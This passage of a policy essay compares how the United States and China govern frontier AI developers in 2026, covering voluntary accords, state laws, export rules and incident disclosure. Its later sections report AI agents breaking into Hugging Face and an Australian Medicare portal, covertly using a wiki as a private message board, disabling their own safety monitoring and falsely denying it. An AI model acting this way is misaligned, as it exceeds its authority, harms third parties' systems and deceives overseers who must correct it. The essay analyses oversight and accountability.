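The companies begin with internal controls. They will monitor what their models can do, and whether the models behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They will also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", plainly a reference to the summer, when OpenAI's agents got out during a test. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, and a rule that applied only at release would have missed that incident. But the signatories set no level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold a model back.

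Each company will also empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes whatever is wrong. Banks have similar teams, on the theory that the people who run a control are bad judges of it. OpenAI could have benefited from one. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside the company had raised safety concerns months before the summer's break-ins and that executives had dismissed them (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does not settle whether an "empowered" team could have overruled those executives.

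Each company will also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator of its choosing. This is the most substantial of the four promises, but its wording is narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed.

Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure the company deals with any problems. The value of this will vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could remove a director who blocked one of his models.

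The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone required them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, adding that the firms would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The penalty for breaking a promise is therefore lost reputation and business, and competitors are responsible for noticing. They have the expertise to spot a lapse, but they don't have access to each other's laboratories, and a company with problems of its own has a reason to keep quiet about a rival's. Johnson described the accord more plainly than the president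 did, as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments.

### What followed the signing

Trump also said that day that he would name an official to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, also listed Vance, Wiles, the defence secretary and the treasury secretary as members.

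It is unclear whether Clayton's group is the committee Trump had in mind. Its known tasks are broader than the accord and mostly concern the government. It is to review the risks of AI and the channels for reporting data leaks, hacks and other security incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to emergencies. The reported tasks do not include checking whether Meta has hired an auditor. The group has 120 days to report, until about February 2027. It is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story.

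The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This language is firmer than the accord's, but the task force has no statutory authority, a weakness that *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) pointed out when Trump announced it. If a laboratory didn't report an incident, Clayton could embarrass it, or Ferguson could check whether the FTC's own powers applied.

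The audits are harder to follow. Outside assessors started work inside some laboratories during the autumn, under agreements with the companies. But the accord's four steps do not require companies to name an auditor, begin by a certain date or publish the findings. Outsiders could not distinguish a company that had finished its first audit by December without announcing it from one that had done nothing.

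### How companies kept the pledges of 2023

Most of these companies had made similar promises before, so there is some evidence of what such promises are worth. In July 2023 Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more firms, including Nvidia, joined over the next year, so xAI is the only signatory of the 2026 accord that had not signed in 2023.

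The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research AI's risks to society and to apply AI to society's largest problems.

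A year later, Heikkilä (2024), in MIT Technology Review, found better red-teaming and more watermarking but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, then scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

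A score based on disclosure can be unfair to a company that does the work without describing it, and there are good reasons not to publish the details of security measures. But two years after a public promise, outsiders still couldn't tell whether the 11 companies with zeros on weight security were protecting their models.

OpenAI scored highest on this measure of how well companies kept their pledges, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The scoring rewarded companies for testing models and publishing reports, and a developer can do both and still lose track of an agent.

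Companies also fell short of their pledges when keeping them became inconvenient. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the customary safety document, until about three weeks later. The delay was short, but a safety report is meant to inform people before they start using the model, and Google faced no penalty. On the whole, the 2023 pledges seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the promised step was easy or good for business.

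### Penalties, rivals and insurers

Critics immediately and correctly complained that the text of the 2026 accord contains no penalties, little detail and no deadlines. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents, whose consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions. CP24 noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

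The signatories disagreed about what they had done. Amodei, who has called for a slowdown, had just signed a document about how to address the risks, yet he said at the White House that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion". He may have seen the document as a first step, since he also called it "a start", and Zuckerberg made the same point. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

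Some of the administration's own arguments are also hard to reconcile with the accord. If frontier models are too complex for an outsider to assess, the external auditor will struggle as much as a government inspector would. If a private auditor can do the work, so could a public one with the same access and enough money to hire the right people. According to the Times report on OpenAI, people inside the company knew about the problem, but the executives they told had other priorities. This is consistent with the argument that developers understand their systems best, but that argument does not show that they will act on what they understand.

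Johnson's second reason for abandoning the earlier House proposals was that consensus had been "elusive". That reason concerns Congress and doesn't depend on how fast the technology changes.

Vance's question about incumbents also applies to the accord. According to Zuckerberg, the leaders at the meeting drafted the principles, and their companies will now revise the standards together, without the start-ups Vance wanted to protect. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, so this doesn't show that donors bought the policy. But a law that applied only to the few companies able to train frontier models would be at least as good for small firms as standards written by the largest ones.

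The argument about competition with China is the hardest to dismiss, because nobody knows how much a given rule would slow an American developer. But Chinese companies already file their models with regulators and wait for approval, so a modest testing duty would not put a burden on American firms that their rivals avoid. Companies' record on voluntary pledges is also worst for the security of model weights. Stolen weights would give China America's leading models without the expense of catching up, so someone who cared mainly about the race might want a binding rule on weight security first.

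Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The best defence of the accord is that voluntary promises can lead to binding rules, as the 2023 pledges did. The companies meant those pledges to last until regulation covered the same ground, and within about three months Biden had made sharing test results compulsory for the largest models. But he did so by executive order, which the next president can revoke, and the rule lasted less than 15 months.

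Courts and investors can put pressure on AI companies without new legislation from Congress. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the lawyers who brought it argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Now that six companies have signed a statement calling these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future", a plaintiff can ask why a defendant lacked them. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that advertised an independent audit but never commissioned one would be taking a legal risk. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which gives them a reason to ask about controls before they buy. These pressures give companies some reason to keep the promises in the accord, but also a reason to make their promises as vague as possible.

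Part of the defence is that insurers could enforce safety, as they have before. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, decades before most American states regulated them, and owners put up with the inspections because they wanted the cover. An AI insurer could likewise require an external audit. But boilers exploded often enough for Hartford to learn what made them fail and to charge accordingly, and one explosion could not bankrupt it. An insurer could probably price the risk that an agent will break into another company's servers, now that this has happened several times. It has no such record for a model that nobody can shut down, and the losses might exceed what it could pay.

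## What the rules require of a frontier developer in each country

Insurers and courts mostly act after something has gone wrong. Whether Chinese developers answer to the state while American ones govern themselves depends on what each must do before that point, and on what happens to a company that refuses. The instruments vary in force. Officials and courts can enforce binding law against a company. A directive gives instructions to officials and affects companies only through them. A technical standard describes good practice. A company can break a voluntary pledge without a legal penalty.

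China makes developers pass more checks before release than the United States does, but most of those checks concern content. The laws written specifically for catastrophic risk from frontier models are American state laws, passed while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

### What a Chinese developer registers

The main binding rule in China is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research that stays inside the company, so a developer can train a frontier model and test it for months without any obligations to the CAC under these measures.

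In China, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before launch. Officials read this to include practically every public chatbot. In practice the filing works much like a licence, though the Chinese term for it, 备案, suggests a notice for the record. Companies wait for a registration number before they open a chatbot to the public.

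The assessment is largely a test of what the chatbot will and won't talk about. TC260 published the method in February 2024, and a national standard that closely follows it, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set of questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. Without that limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

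The 31 risks begin with subversion of state power and threats to national unity, followed by discrimination, violations of commercial secrets and personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list does not include a model hacking its way out of a test environment. The T in the standard's number marks it as voluntary, but a binding rule makes it compulsory in practice, because an applicant who ignored the tests that officials expect to see would be unlikely to succeed.

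After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as those on data security and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can warn the provider or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

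Several narrower rules are also binding. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and sound. In April 2026 the government issued rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. An agent that broke into another company's servers would probably trigger that duty, but one that only deceived its evaluators would not.

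China's 2023 Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review come closest to regulating work inside the laboratory. A company working in ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee. Outside experts must then re-examine certain projects, including models that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. A frontier model could plausibly fall into either category. But the reviewers consider ethics broadly, and the measures do not prescribe a test of whether a model can hack or help with biological weapons.

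Article 20 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to monitoring AI risks, but it imposes no duty on developers and carries no penalty. Other amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. A developer could face that fine if its poor security let an attacker cripple a power grid, but not for building a dangerous model.

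*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a sceptical look at Beijing's new standing as the cautious AI power, calls China's regulations inadequate because they concentrate on harm to consumers, children and businesses and do little to assess frontier risks. That criticism is fair when applied to the binding rules.

### Agents, standards and the missing AI law

Most Chinese official documents on keeping AI systems under control carry no penalty. The most relevant to developers are the Implementation Opinions on AI agents, which the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. According to the summary in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, they sort decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know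 what an agent is doing and to make the final decision, and an agent must not exceed its authorisation. The Opinions also call for the ability to intervene in and block improper behaviour.

An agent that followed those rules would not have broken into Hugging Face. But the Opinions are a directive, and they rely for enforcement on industry self-regulation, company credit ratings and disciplinary action against abuses such as false advertising and concealed defects. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Shihui Partners, read them as a guide for governments, state-owned firms and large platforms that want to run pilots. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) also links the Opinions to Beijing's plan for smart devices and agents to reach a 70% adoption rate by 2027. The Opinions could gain more force later, since they support mandatory standards for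 agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

TC260's documents cover catastrophic risk in the most detail but have the least legal force. Besides its safety framework, the committee issued ethics and safety guidelines in May 2026 that call for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in Beijing, described them as a "principle-based and reference technical document". Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the guidelines, much as American executives helped draft the White House accord.

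China's standards-setters also divide their attention among many kinds of AI standards. A 2024 national plan, translated by CSET as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), called for more than 50 new AI standards by 2026. Safety and governance was one of the plan's seven parts. Much of the rest concerned chips, data formats, interfaces and industrial uses, where standards mainly help products work together.

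A general AI law could turn some of this guidance into duties, but China has not passed one. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on it. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 official and scholarly documents from 2017 to October 2026, includes two drafts of such a law that scholars wrote in 2024. One came from a research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the legislature had not asked for it. Wang Xinrui expected "small-incision" laws, each aimed at a typical risk, because AI products change quickly. That approach is reasonable for existing chatbots and agents, but it would not cover a danger that has no product category yet.

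### Export law as a check on frontier models

One binding Chinese rule singles out the strongest models, but it governs exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministries would finish the list after comments closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers abroad immediately.

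Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that the list divides controlled technologies into prohibited ones, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need an export licence. Companies may export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's most sensitive "core data" and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

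China's export controls also depend on a model's size and rank. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists the thresholds for large models, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The commerce ministry's reasons for the controls included the danger of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, so safety is at least part of the purpose.

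The rule would, however, be a weak safeguard against misuse. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), because such access would not count as an export. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministries are mainly controlling who can possess the technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents the revision, which also adds entries for solar cells and gene therapies, as a way to stop core technologies leaving the country.

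Chinese scholars had proposed something closer to a safety rule. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Huang Li for a "negative list" of models that developers could not release openly. The list would cover any model whose published weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Officials would have to test what a model can do to apply such a list, whereas they can apply a limit of 2 trillion parameters by reading a specification.

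The registrations so far don't suggest close technical inspection. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered models it had recently released and others it expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Officials can't have tested the final version of any model MiniMax had not finished. They may have looked at plans, data and ownership, which would fit a trade rule.

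Washington had used export law on frontier models four months earlier, and more drastically. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. A wilful breach of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

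Anthropic responded by taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It cut off Americans as well, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). By the end of June, Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

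The legal basis for the American letter was doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that export law governs transfers of sensitive technology, while the Commerce Department was restricting use. Someone who types a question into a chatbot receives an answer but never obtains the model. The Chinese ministries' draft distinguishes between using a model and obtaining it, so the American letter was stricter about access. It effectively shut down two frontier models for at least several days, although the US government was supposedly committed to self-governance.

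### What the federal government can ask for

Ordinary federal policy is much less strict. Under the order on AI innovation and security that Trump signed in early June, a developer can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials could then look for ways to use it for hacking and warn the owners of vulnerable software before criminals had the model. But the order is a directive to agencies, so a developer that declines breaks no law. If testers found something alarming, officials would have to either persuade the company to delay the release or use another legal power, as Commerce did within days.

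The Federal Trade Commission has more power over companies, but on a different subject. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

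A company can't ignore a subpoena, because the agency can ask a court to enforce it. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. The case normally ends in an order or settlement, with fines if the company later breaks it. The investigation therefore lets the government compel laboratories to disclose what happened inside them, but it sets no rule on how dangerous a model may be. If a developer honestly told its customers about a frightening capability, it would be hard to accuse of deception, and the agency would have to argue that the release itself was unfair.

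### The state laws on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

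A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from using its models internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send state officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

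The duty to follow the framework matters most for the comparison with China. A company still chooses its own safety rules, but once it has published them, breaking them is illegal. The usual contrast with China leaves out this penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this duty by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework, and no fine appears to have followed.

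The law has limits. State officials cannot block a release, however bad the assessment, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change with a justification. The fine for one violation amounts to at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Several kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt, so a break-in by an AI agent may not qualify if it injures nobody. The computing threshold, like the one in Biden's order, can miss a frontier model trained efficiently.

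New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. Illinois has also passed a law, and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* describes all three states' laws as requiring top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

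Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for ways to withhold certain funds from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the White House asked Congress for legislation in 2026. Congress does not appear to have passed an override by early December, so California's law remained in force.

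The usual argument for a federal override of state AI laws, that 50 different rulebooks would burden companies and especially small ones, is weaker for frontier laws than for other AI rules. New York copied much of California's approach, and start-ups fall below the revenue threshold. A federal law with the same duties would add little to developers' burden, but overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove the only binding American rules aimed at catastrophic risk.

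| Instrument | Kind | What a frontier developer must do | Penalty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding law | Assess and register before public launch; remove and report illegal content | Warning, up to suspension | Content, data |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | Law that binds the state | Nothing directly | None | Development and risk monitoring |
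| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Directive | Keep agents within their authorisation; leave users the final say | None directly | Consumers, control of agents |
| TC260 framework and guidelines | Technical standard | Nothing; good practice only | None | Broad, including loss of control |
| Interim export registration, October 2026 | Binding law | Register certain transfers abroad | Under trade law | National security, data |
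| **United States** | | | | |
| Early access order, June 2026 | Directive | Nothing; up to 30 days' access is voluntary | None | National security |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Binding on one company | Get a licence before foreigners have access | Fines, prison | National security |
| FTC Act | Binding law | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices; answer subpoenas | Orders, then fines | Consumers |
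| California SB 53, 2026 | Binding law | Publish and follow a framework; report on releases and incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding law | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Catastrophic risk |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Pledge | Nothing; controls and audits are promises | None | Broad |

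### How GPT-6.2 Astra reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and rates it "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level on the company's own scale. No American law required OpenAI to tell any government that it had begun or finished training the model. By then the company was voluntarily monitoring all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models of this strength.

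OpenAI also came up with the rating itself, since no statute defines "Critical". But if the rating triggers duties under the framework that OpenAI published for California, the company has to carry them out or risk a fine, so its original pledge may now be legally binding. An outsider would need to compare the framework with OpenAI's internal records to tell whether the company had complied.

The strongest outside evidence for the "Critical" rating came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model on its hardest simulated company network. The network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the model compromised it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error had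 given the model extra starting access. An ordinary customer would not have these advantages, but the institute still concluded that the result supported the rating.

OpenAI had no legal duty to submit to that test. The institute published its findings on 1 December, after the release. It is unclear how much of the testing took place before the release, whether OpenAI gave the US government early access under the June order, or whether officials objected to anything they saw.

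If the model crossed the computing threshold, which outsiders can't readily confirm, California law required OpenAI to publish a report at release that included a summary of its risk assessment. OpenAI published a system card, its usual safety report. The law let the company choose its tests, and nobody had to approve the release, even though OpenAI had put the model in its highest category of cyber risk.

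### How Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro got out

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights on 27 July, as Cheung and Wang recount. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that the Chinese government allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. An upgraded version, K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI announced in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the model was available through its apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

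Moonshot needed a registered service to offer K3.1 Pro to the public in China, and had to keep its filing up to date. It can't be established whether the CAC examined the new version or let the company continue under an earlier registration, or whether anyone carried out an ethics review during development. A full content assessment would have shown officials how the chatbot handles political questions, but little about how well it can hack.

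Moonshot chose to limit its model's hacking skills. No Chinese rule appears to have required this, and none would have required it to go further. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. When Moonshot tested its models on attacking real software flaws, the released version succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the hacking material and 33.3% for K3, the model from three months earlier that it replaced. Removing the material made some difference, but the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3.

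Moonshot probably needed no permission to upload K3's weights in July. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and a file that anyone abroad can download isn't such a service. The export list did not yet have the new entries, and contract registration is hard to apply to a free download.

By late October the position had changed, and Moonshot probably had to register before it published K3.1 Pro's weights. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, above the draft threshold of 2 trillion, and uploading its weights to an American platform transfers them abroad. MiniMax's notice also indicates that companies understood registration to be necessary for open-source releases. Moonshot could perhaps have argued that K3.1 Pro was only a further-trained version of a model already in the public domain, but the new weights were not public until it released them. The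 broadcaster's account named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, but Moonshot may well have registered in the following two weeks.

An engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of such large models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale. That is a fair point about individual hobbyists, but less reassuring about criminal groups that can rent servers, and the cost of running a model usually falls. Nobody can recall the files once people have copied them, so a check before the upload matters much more for an open-weight model than for one like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI can switch off.

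| Step | GPT-6.2 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a government of the training run | Not required | No general duty |
| Ethics review during development | Not required | Possibly required; not established |
| Content assessment and registration | Not required | Required for a service in China; a new review is not established |
| Test of hacking ability | Company's choice | Company's choice |
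| Measures to limit hacking | Required if in OpenAI's published framework | Voluntary |
| Early access for the home government | Voluntary; not established | Not established |
| Published safety report | Required in California above the threshold | Not required |
| Registration to send weights abroad | Does not arise, as the weights are closed | Probably required; not established |

### What would settle the question

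Written rules can't show how a government acts when a powerful company wants to release a dangerous model, but a published decision could. In China, the clearest evidence would be the CAC refusing to register a frontier model, and publishing its reasons, because the model resisted shutdown or was too good at hacking. Local CAC offices have publicly punished small services that launched without an assessment or produced banned content. There appears to be no published refusal, fine or recall on grounds of catastrophic risk.

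China has intervened against AI companies on other grounds. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based start-up that makes AI agents, and ordered the companies to unwind the deal. That decision came from a foreign investment review, so it shows Beijing's wish to keep valuable technology but offers almost no evidence about the safety of Manus's agents. Outsiders can't tell whether the CAC privately rejects dangerous models or checks only content.

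If California's attorney general won a case against a developer for breaking its own framework, that would show the state law can be enforced. Losing because the framework was too vague would be nearly as informative, since it would show other companies that vague wording can protect them.

The order to Anthropic already comes close to a recall, but it is hard to classify. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

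Both reasons may have been real. A weak safeguard would make the model more useful to American criminals as well as foreign spies, but restricting only foreigners is an odd way to stop American criminals. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order when it issued it. If Commerce released the technical findings behind the order, outsiders could judge whether it had withdrawn an unsafe product or used a safety flaw to justify keeping a strategic technology at home. For K3.1 Pro, the equivalent evidence would be Moonshot's export registration, if it has one, and any test results that officials asked to see before the weights went online.

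## What happened when models misbehaved

No regulator in either country has published a decision to stop a model for safety reasons alone, so the best evidence of how the two systems work is what happened in 2026 after AI agents acted without authorisation. The American record is long, mainly because two companies published much of it. China's public record is much smaller, and it is easy to infer too much from that difference.

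### Who heard about OpenAI's agents

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said the July break-in at Hugging Face went through a conventional security response and became public the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the break-in on 26 August, but that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. That is fairly quick and open for a company explaining a security failure.

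OpenAI handled another case very differently, keeping quiet for weeks until outside researchers published the evidence around the start of September. From mid-May, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, and used it as a private message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). They made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because the "misalignment" resembled cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

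OpenAI classed the Hugging Face case as a security breach, which companies have long had procedures for disclosing. It classed the wiki case as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend. The company admitted that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and that the distinction between the two categories was getting harder to maintain. An agent can be out of control without stealing anything, so a company that sorts incidents this way may withhold some of the cases that matter most to people worried about loss of control.

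The Australian government waited longer than Hugging Face to be told of a breach. In June an OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached restricted files. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The company said the agent had seen aggregate data and file names but no patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected.

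Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in September and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. His government started a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Albanese considered the direct effects minor, but ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he was "extremely concerned".

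On 24 July, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government system by then, but OpenAI did not tell the government until almost seven weeks after the notice. It is unclear when the company found out. Either it knew in July and withheld the news from a government that was publicly discussing its agents, or its monitoring missed the intrusion for weeks.

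After the Hugging Face break-in, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan later said that the company had refused to answer. Their letter had no legal force, unlike the FTC's subpoenas. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that other members demanded urgent action and that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it.

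OpenAI became more forthcoming in the autumn. It had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

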